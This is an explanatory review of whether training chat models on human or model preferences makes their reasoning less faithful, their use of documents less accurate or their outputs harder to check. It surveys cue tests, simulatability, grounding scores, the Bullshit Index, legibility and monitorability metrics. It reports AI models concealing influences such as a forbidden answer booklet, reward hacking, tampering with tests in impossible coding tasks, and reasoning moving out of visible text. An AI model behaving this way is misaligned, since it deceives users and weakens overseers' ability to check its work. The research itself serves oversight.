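# Does training chat models to please users make their outputs less faithful or harder to check?

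## The question and the training behind it

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people rate highly. People use the models' text to get answers, but also to learn how the model reached an answer, to find out what a document contains, and to decide whether to believe what the model wrote. Researchers have asked whether training for high ratings makes the text less useful for those other purposes.

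Suppose a student gives a chat model an algebra problem and a booklet of solved problems, and tells it not to use the solutions. The booklet happens to include a solution to this problem. The model often gets the problem wrong without that solution, so it takes the answer from the booklet, but its response presents a derivation and never mentions the booklet. The student sees a correct answer, a clear method and apparent obedience, and clicks the thumbs-up. If the developer uses that click in training, the model becomes more likely to do the same again. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) ran a similar test in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, with scores from automatic scorers instead of students. They found that selecting for high scores tended to increase reliance on the forbidden solution without a matching increase in how often the model admitted using it.

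Every line of the student's derivation may be valid algebra, but the derivation gives a misleading picture of how the student got the answer. A rater who has only the text cannot detect this.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, from an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given a question, it may well produce four more questions, as an exam paper would.

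In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. People write some of these responses and other models write some, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Nobody scores the model's own answers at this stage, but the training can still change how the model explains itself, since a model that imitates confident worked solutions will write its own in the same way. A comparison between a base model and a finished chat model therefore mixes the effect of imitation with the effect of training for approval.

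Then developers collect comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which both responses come from the model being trained. The label is a single bit, so it doesn't show whether the rater picked a response because it was correct, because it was clear or because it looked obedient.

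Developers fit a reward model to many such records. The model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater chooses response A over response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either response. If A scores one point higher, the rater chooses it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

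In the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, treats this pairing of reward model and algorithm as the standard framework.

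Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the main alternative, trains the model on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Despite its name, DPO can still depend on a reward model, because researchers often produce the comparisons by sampling several responses and having a reward model rank them, as Ferreira and colleagues did. An experiment with DPO may therefore measure the effect of training on a reward model's rankings.

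Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, also go through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which is often confused with preference optimisation. It rewards results that a program can check, such as an answer that matches the key or code that passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the clearest example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped instruction tuning and rewarded the model only for a correct final result and the required layout. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm favoured those that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but the chains of thought were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. This training didn't use raters' approval, so poor readability in a reasoning model is not by itself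 evidence that preference optimisation makes outputs harder to read.

DeepSeek trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages. It started with supervised training on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. Next came another round of supervised training, followed by a second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of those steps. It found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

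Other developers order their training differently. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained the open model Olmo 3 Think with instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable rewards and another model's judgments (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). OpenAI says the reward signals it combines for ChatGPT include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules and whether users like the answers. When a new release is less faithful than the old one, any of these stages or signals could be responsible. Olmo 3 is unusually useful here because its developers published the model as it stood after each stage, so outsiders can test the stages separately.

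### Whose preferences

In this literature, "preference" can mean a paid annotator's judgment, a user's reaction, or the output of a model used in place of either.

Paid annotators work from guidelines, and their employers can check their work, for example by including questions with known answers. But annotators often lack knowledge of the case. An annotator comparing two summaries of a stranger's lease may not know much about leases or what the stranger was worried about.

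Users know what they were asking, but nobody holds them to any standard when they click on the response they prefer. Cai and Li describe a user's attentiveness as a number η between 0 and 1. If a fraction p of people would prefer response A, this user picks A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). At η = 0, the user chooses at random. If 70 per cent of people would prefer A, a user with η = 0.5 picks it 60 per cent of the time.

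More data would fix the problem of inattention, but a reaction button also measures something other than quality. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of Meta's chatbot responses would get a heart emoji from users. About one message in a thousand gets one, and the hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. The team then trained chat models with different weights on predicted hearts. At the highest weight, hearts in a live test rose by 28 per cent, while scores fell on two other reward models, which the team had fitted to annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. When pushed too far, the training also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which annotators following a guideline would presumably not have rewarded.

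Reward models, and the general-purpose chat models that developers use as judges, sometimes favour different responses than people do. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared the models' choices with those of a majority of three human judges. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. This is not a general rate of disagreement, because the researchers tested features they already suspected the models of misjudging. People picked the flattering response about 50 per cent of the time and reward models did so about as often, but chat models acting as judges picked it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

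More recent comparisons support this. In *DSArena* (2026), where AI agents carried out data analyses, human users gave relatively more weight to clear visual presentation, and model judges to statistical justification. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human and model judges can also differ in how they penalise inconsistent citations. It recommends giving model judges access to the cited documents, without which a judge has little chance of catching a misquotation.

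Some preference data is made without any human or model judging the responses. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family, using the difference in ability in place of a rating. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys other methods in which the model being trained grades its own responses. So we can't tell whose preferences a model was trained to satisfy, if anyone's, just from knowing that it went through DPO.

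A result for one source of feedback may not hold for another. A user who has the lease can see that the summary gets the notice period wrong, but an annotator without it can't. A reward model may catch the error if its input includes the lease and it handles long documents well. In the example of the student's booklet, the relevant fact is inside the model's computation, and students, annotators and ordinary reward models all see only text. Findings about concealed influences should therefore carry over between sources better than findings about flattery or misquotation. The size of the effect could still vary, because it depends on how harshly each rater marks down a response that admits to breaking the rule.

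### Three properties, and the texts that have them

Faithfulness to reasoning is how closely the stated reasons match the factors that produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines it similarly, as how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning. Faithfulness to input is how well a response reports the supplied material accurately and adds nothing the material doesn't support. Legibility is how well a given judge, in limited time, can tell from the text whether an answer is right.

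Faithfulness and ease of checking can fail separately. For example, a user might upload a company's accounts, which show revenue rising from £40 million to £46 million, and ask for the growth rate. The correct answer is 15 per cent.

Suppose the model copies "15 per cent" from a press release in the same upload but says it got the figure by dividing 46 by 40. The output fails only on faithfulness to reasoning, because it misstates where the figure came from. The numbers still match the accounts, and anyone can check the division.

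Suppose the model really does the division and shows it, but adds that the auditors have approved the figure, when the first page of the accounts is marked "unaudited". The response misreports the accounts, even though the growth rate is right, the working is genuine, and the reader can verify both in seconds.

A model could also fail on legibility alone, by working through the quarterly figures in two pages of unexplained abbreviations. Even if every line accurately reflected the accounts and the calculation the model performed, a reader with five minutes could not tell whether the result was right.

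None of the three is the same as correctness. If the accounts contain a misprint, a response can report them exactly, show its real working, make the sum easy to check against the page, and still be wrong about the company. Plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation seems, is different from all of these. The division in the press-release case is entirely plausible. People also mistake plausibility for legibility, because both make a reader more willing to accept an answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible only if judges accept it when it is correct and are not fooled by similar-looking incorrect solutions. They also observe that a solution can be legible without explaining how the model reasoned, and vice versa.

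It also matters whether a study examines the final answer the user asked for, a self-explanation or the chain of thought. A self-explanation is a model's account to the user of why it answered as it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this account reflects real introspection, since the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, with no special access to its own workings. The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. Some products show it to the user, while others hide it or show a summary. In the booklet experiment, the chain of thought was part of the response and also served as the explanation, which is common in older studies but much less so in current products.

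Training does not affect all of these equally. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the helpfulness reward assessed only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety reward assessed both. A hidden chain of thought that no rater scores might stay candid while the answer becomes more polished. It might also get shorter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

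People who oversee AI systems care about a broader property, monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor could learn that the model used the booklet from a stray remark in its hidden chain of thought, even though its explanation to the student left this out.

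### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that preference optimisation leaves a model's text less faithful to its reasoning, less faithful to its input or less legible than it would have been without that stage. A loss on any one of these properties, for any one source of preferences, would make the claim true, so it is not very informative until someone adds which property, whose preferences, which text and how large a loss.

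The strong claim is that the harm from preference optimisation grows with capability. To support it, the gap between models trained with and without preference optimisation must be wider for more capable models; a general decline is not enough. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki et al. (2026) at OpenAI examined two rough indicators: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control the content of their chain of thought. Lower prediction error in pretraining and some changes of architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control. The group expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models scale. But better pretraining and different architectures don't involve anyone's approval, so part of that trend could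 appear even if preference optimisation did no harm. The weak claim could also be true and the strong one false if the harm stayed level as models improved, or fell because raters and their tools improved faster.

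## How faithfulness and legibility are measured

To test either the weak or the strong claim, researchers need to score a model's text with and without preference optimisation. They use separate tests to measure how faithful the model's stated reasons are, how faithfully it uses documents, and how easy its text is to check. Two tests of the same property can give conflicting results for the same response.

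### Cue tests

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, so they plant one. In a cue test, a researcher records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a hint towards a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. The score is

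faithfulness = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) ÷ (all switched answers).

Suppose a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The faithfulness score is 25 per cent, because the 60 unchanged answers don't count. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in 2025. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated it on three small chat models and counted at least 80 per cent of the changed answers as unfaithful.

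A model can also choose the hinted option by chance. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model that guesses among four options and so picks the hinted one 25 per cent of the time without any hint. With the hint, it follows the suggestion 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85 per cent of the time. The hint's total effect is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. From the two rates alone, a researcher can conclude that the hint caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71 per cent, of the hinted answers. The true share is 0.80/0.85, or 94 per cent, but the researcher cannot observe it. The gap shrinks when the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, so the paper recommends open-ended questions over multiple choice.

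Small samples can also make a hint appear to work when it doesn't. If a hint has no effect, about half of the estimated effects will still be above zero by chance, and a researcher who keeps those questions will be scoring noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, now use some of their samples to decide whether a hint works on a question and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, they found that an apparent decline late in one reinforcement learning run was noise.

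Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. A chain of thought might note that the user is a conservative and then argue the conservative side, without ever stating that it is tailoring the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, therefore looked for a stated decision to act on the cue. They calculated three rates:

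- cue-following rate (CFR) = answers that follow the cue ÷ all answers given with a cue
- verbalised commitment rate (VCR) = cue-following answers whose reasoning states the decision ÷ all cue-following answers
- unverbalised adoption rate (UAR) = CFR × (1 − VCR)

If 50 answers out of 100 follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision in 20 of them, CFR is 0.5, VCR is 0.4 and UAR is 0.3. If five answers follow the cue and the reasoning never states the decision, VCR is worse, at 0, but UAR is better, at 0.05. VCR measures how often the reasoning discloses the cue's influence when the model follows the cue, while UAR measures how often a user would encounter an undisclosed influence.

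All these scores depend heavily on the set-up. Gema and colleagues tested 15 models, and each stated its decision less often when the same cue arrived in a tool's output instead of the user's message. The drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on the 0-to-1 scale. A second judge model gave all 15 a higher VCR on the same transcripts. The kind of hint also matters. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A cue-test score is therefore poor evidence of how faithful a model is in general, but better evidence of a change between two versions of a model if the hint, its position and the judge stay the same.

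### Is an unmentioned hint a sign of unfaithfulness?

In the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, first circulated in 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought can mislead people about how a model reached its answer, and that nobody should treat it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They still recommend using it for communication and monitoring. Much of the evidence for this concern comes from cue tests.

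Zaman and Srivastava object that cue tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread across a large network, so a few paragraphs can describe only a small part of it. An explanation that omits the professor's hint could still describe other factors that contributed to the answer.

To check this, they took responses that had failed the cue test, replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and looked at whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning must have been contributing something. In many settings this happened with more than 20 per cent of the failed responses, and in one with 60 per cent. They also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one Llama model, at least half of the responses they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. (Answer-change rates need care in comparisons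 between models, since *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that they can partly reflect how accurate a model is.)

Next they asked whether the model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Suppose that n sampled responses switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint. The probability that at least one of k responses drawn from the n mentions it is

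faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 10 and c = 2, faithful@1 is 0.2 and faithful@4 is 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67. For the professor hint, one small model got close to 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the two others stayed below 0.5. When the researchers hid the hint in the prompt's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. But a user normally reads one response, and a disclosure in some other sample is no help to that user. The flat results also suggest that there are hints these models hardly ever disclose, however many samples one draws.

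Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(prompt, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer for a given prompt and chain of thought. The direct effect comes from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect comes from keeping the original prompt and substituting the reasoning that the model wrote when it had the hint:

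direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

If the baseline probability is 0.10, and the two substitutions raise it to 0.40 and 0.45, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. So the reasoning text contributed to the answer rather than only justifying it afterward.

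This is a good argument against treating every failed cue test as proof that the reasoning didn't affect the answer, but it doesn't show that a reader could learn about the hint from the text. In the example of the student's booklet, the derivation might well steer the model towards its final answer while concealing that the method came from the forbidden solution. Zaman and Srivastava describe the cue test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. Used this way, it suits the question of whether preference optimisation makes models less likely to report such influences, though a low score doesn't show whether the rest of the explanation is faithful.

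Both sides of the dispute usually rely on a model to decide whether the reasoning mentions the hint, which is a technical weakness. Zaman and Srivastava's judge model agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on responses that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

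### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer, it should help a reader predict how the model will answer other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) made this into a test called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation. The reader then predicts the model's answers to related questions, or says that the explanation doesn't settle them. There are two scores:

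precision = correct predictions ÷ predictions made

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions the reader could predict

For example, a user asks whether a lease allows a dog, and the model answers no, because the lease bans all pets. A reader would predict "no" for a cat or a goldfish, and would make no prediction about a bicycle. If the model then says no to the cat and yes to the goldfish, one of the two predictions is correct, so precision is 1/2. If the cat and goldfish questions have a similarity of 0.7, generality is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the model had said only that the lease bans dogs, the reader could have predicted its answers about other dogs and little else, which might give perfect precision but very low generality.

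Precision doesn't measure how much the explanation helped, because a reader who knows about leases might make the same predictions without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by having the reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. If accuracy goes from 60 to 75 per cent, the explanation has added 15 percentage points.

Recent studies disagree about whether a model's explanations make its behavior easier to predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations improved predictions for every model it evaluated, and that models' explanations of themselves contained information an outside observer lacked. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of five other models. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors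 but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of task.

Most of this work uses language models as the readers because they are cheaper than people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such readers can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case the score is little evidence of the explanation's quality. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users as well as models. The method is also harder to apply to long answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if the model's output falls within the range the reader expected, but no reader can list every summary in that range.

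Whether the test exposes a concealed influence depends on which related questions it includes. If the student's model says it solved the problem by factorising, a reader will expect it to solve similar problems. If the booklet also contains the solutions to those problems, the model will get them right and the false explanation will look accurate. Only problems whose solutions are not in the booklet would reveal that something was wrong.

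### Grounding scores

Faithfulness to input is easier to measure because the researcher has the source document. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used two common methods, one for short answers the model should copy from the text and another for answers in the model's own words.

Copied answers were scored by span coverage, which is 1 if the answer appears in the source as a continuous piece of text, ignoring trivial differences in formatting, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a lease sets a notice period of two months and a deposit of six weeks' rent. If a user asks for the notice period, the answer "two months" scores 1 and "three months" scores 0. But "two months" also scores 1 if the user asks about the deposit, because those words are in the lease.

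For summaries and longer answers, they used a model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one sentence supports another. A program splits the source and the response into sentences and the entailment model scores every pair. Each response sentence keeps its best score, and the response as a whole gets the average:

grounding = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ e(sᵢ, rⱼ),

where e(sᵢ, rⱼ) is how strongly source sentence i supports response sentence j, and m is the number of sentences in the response. If the response gives the right notice period (best score 0.95) and then wrongly adds that the landlord pays for gas (best score 0.05), its grounding score is 0.50.

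Taking the best single match can give a correct calculation a low score. In the example of the company accounts, the two years' revenue figures might be in different sentences, and the growth rate follows only from the two together. A summary that leaves out the lease's break clause, by contrast, loses no points for the omission, because each sentence it does contain has support.

Length can also distort comparisons. Chat training tends to make answers longer, and a longer answer has more room for unsupported statements. Wu and colleagues therefore scored short and long responses separately, to see whether length alone explained any change in grounding.

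### The Bullshit Index

A model may have accurate information and still say something else. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how much a model's claims depend on what it believes. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech produced with indifference to truth.

They estimate belief by putting the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability, p, that it assigns to the answer "true". The claim, y, is what the model tells the user, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The index is

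BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in statements it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it claims true, true, false, false. Then μ₁ = 0.85, μ₀ = 0.15, σ ≈ 0.354 and q = 0.5, so r ≈ 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If the model changes its third claim to "true", r falls to about 0.65 and the index rises to about 0.35. If it instead claims the opposite of what it believes about all four statements, r is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01, because a systematic liar is not indifferent to truth. Liang and colleagues therefore use the sign of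 r to distinguish lying from sincerity.

The index is undefined if every claim is "true", because the "false" group then has no average belief and the correlation can't be calculated. A shopping assistant that learned through preference optimisation to promise customers that every product has every feature would be about as indifferent to truth as possible, but its index would be undefined. Researchers therefore need to report the share of positive claims alongside the index.

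Another weakness is that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the index uses to measure belief, may not match whatever guides its conversation with a customer. The index also covers only explicit claims, so it would miss a salesman who truthfully mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its risks. To catch such cases, Liang and colleagues had a model label responses for misleading truths, empty rhetoric, vague wording and unsupported claims. People agreed poorly with one another about these labels (Krippendorff's α was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though the model matched the human majority in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

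A model that sincerely reports false beliefs will score close to 0, so a low index does not mean that the model is right. The index is relevant to faithfulness to input only when the model's beliefs come from material it was given, such as a table of product features.

### Can a judge tell right from wrong?

To measure legibility, researchers show solutions to a judge and count the judge's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. They also used small language models as judges, some with a thousandth of the computing power of the model that wrote the solutions.

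They based their definition on two conditions from the theory of proof systems, in which a prover writes solutions and a verifier accepts or rejects them. Completeness means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. In symbols, with c = 1 for a correct solution and v = 1 for an accepted one:

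- completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1
- soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ in the same model family, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

No real model or person meets these conditions, so Kirchner and colleagues used looser versions. The honest prover should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of the honest prover's correct solutions but rarely accept wrong solutions from provers trained to deceive it.

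This means reporting both the judge's accuracy and its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a judge sees 50 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones, and accepts 45 of the correct and 20 of the wrong. It has correctly accepted 45 solutions and correctly rejected 30, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. Its false acceptance rate is 20/50, or 40 per cent.

A judge's accuracy alone can be misleading. A judge who accepts every answer is right 60 per cent of the time when the model solves 60 per cent of the problems, and 90 per cent of the time when a better model solves 90 per cent. The judge is no better at spotting wrong answers, and the text may be no clearer. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, is 100 per cent in both cases.

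The scores also depend on who is judging. A mathematician may ignore the text and work out the answer, in which case the score would reflect the mathematician's skill. The contractors might have caught more errors with five minutes instead of 45 seconds. A low false acceptance rate on a model's ordinary mistakes doesn't guarantee a low rate on deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a limited set of attacks.

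Other researchers use "legibility" more loosely. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) criticizes the inconsistent definitions and points out that reasoning can read smoothly while skipping steps that only a strong model could fill in. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a model rate the reasoning's legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and separately its coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) combine the two ratings, each from 0 to 4, by taking the square root of their product, so a clear text with large gaps (4 for legibility, 1 for coverage) gets 2. These ratings are easy to collect and don't require known answers. But a well-written argument for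 a wrong answer could get full marks on both, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone would catch the error.

### Clear steps and important steps

Even a reader who follows every step may not know which of them led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this directly. They cut a chain of thought off after each step and had the model finish it 50 times from that point, counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability:

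advantage = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing from before the step).

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine self-checking. The first didn't change the probability, but the second led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent, an advantage of 0.42.

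Only about 2 per cent of the steps in a small Qwen model's solutions to standard mathematics problems changed the probability by more than 0.1. Du and colleagues then asked other models to find those steps by reading the text. Sampling noise limits how well any judge could do, and the best of the models they prompted reached about a ninth of that limit. Models they trained for the task reached about half of it on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent on solutions with right ones. The result for wrong answers may overstate the trained models' ability, since the important step in those solutions is often the line that states the answer, which is easy to guess.

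They also measured advantage in a cue test, using 100 stories in which someone asks whether they behaved badly. Without a cue, 58 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one reasoning step that affected the answer. With a cue suggesting a verdict, only 15 per cent did, because the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began. A response could therefore pass the test by mentioning the cue even if none of its reasoning affected the answer.

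A low advantage doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary. A capable model may need each intermediate result to work through a logical formula, but if it would reliably produce that result on every attempt, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer. The models were also small, the problems were mostly mathematical, and the judges were language models rather than people. Within those limits, the finding suggests that raters who reward clear reasoning may have little idea whether the clear parts produced the answer.

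### Monitorability

Someone overseeing a model often needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it cheated on a test, so Guan and colleagues define monitorability narrowly, as how accurately a monitor can predict one specified property of a model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text. A candid explanation in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Monitorability also doesn't require the model to write out every step of its reasoning. A model doing long multiplication can skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning.

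Their score, which they call g-mean², is the true positive rate times the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving responses that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless responses that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor with rates of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72. A monitor that flags half of all responses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

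Many studies of classifiers report F1 instead, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses. F1 changes with how often the model misbehaves, even if the monitor is just as good at spotting it. Take the monitor with rates of 0.8 and 0.9 and give it 1,000 responses from each of two models:

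| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving responses | 500 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 40 |
| Misses | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| g-mean² | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Model B's F1 makes it look much harder to monitor, but the only difference is that it misbehaves less often. F1 can also be high for a useless monitor. If 90 per cent of responses involve misbehaviour, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of about 0.95. Preference optimisation may well change how often a model misbehaves, so F1 could rise or fall after training even if monitorability stayed the same.

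G-mean² does not show how many alarms would be false in use. If one response in 10,000 involved misbehaviour, the same monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case but still score 0.72.

To calculate the score, researchers need to know in which responses the model misbehaved. Some tasks are designed to make this clear. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes all the tests, the model must have tampered with something. Guan and colleagues also use mathematics and physics problems that can be solved only with one of a few known theorems, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. These problems have no clear negative cases, because a model that gives a wrong answer may have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic error, so the team calculates only the true positive rate.

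In cue tests, nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused, so the team compares the monitor's flags with the smallest share of answers the hint could have caused. In the earlier example, where that share was 71 per cent, a monitor that flags 60 per cent of the hinted answers gets a true positive rate of 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85, and one that flags 71 per cent or more gets 1. The team then multiplies the true positive rate by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for responses with the hint and one for responses without it. They use the geometric mean so that a monitor can't make up for failures on the first group by doing well on the second.

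### Which property each instrument tests

| Instrument | What researchers score | Property | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue test | Whether the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer | Faithfulness to reasoning, for one planted influence | Influences that nobody planted |
| Counterfactual simulatability | How well an explanation helps a reader predict other answers | Faithfulness to reasoning | Influences that stay the same across the related questions |
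| Step advantage | How much each step changes the probability of the final answer | Importance of each step, as a check on faithfulness to reasoning | Steps that are necessary but predictable |
| Span coverage and entailment | Whether the source supports the answer or each of its sentences | Faithfulness to input | Omissions, and conclusions drawn from several sentences |
| Bullshit Index | Whether claims follow the model's measured beliefs | Sincerity; faithfulness to input only if the beliefs come from supplied material | Misleading truths, and models that make the same claim every time |
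| Judge accuracy and false acceptance rate | Whether a judge with limited time or ability can tell right answers from wrong | Legibility | How the model reached the answer |
| Ratings of clarity and coverage | Whether the reasoning looks readable and complete | Readability, a weak proxy for legibility | Well-written errors |
| g-mean² | Whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour | Monitorability | The number of false alarms when the behaviour is rare |

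## Theoretical arguments for and against a cost

There are reasons to expect preference optimisation to lower some of these scores and raise others. Most of these reasons depend on what raters can see and what they reward.

### The hidden process

Suppose one model works out a student's problem, another copies the answer from an answer booklet, and both write the same derivation. The student will rate them equally, so training on those ratings doesn't favour the honest method. If copying produces the right answer more often, it will get more approval overall.

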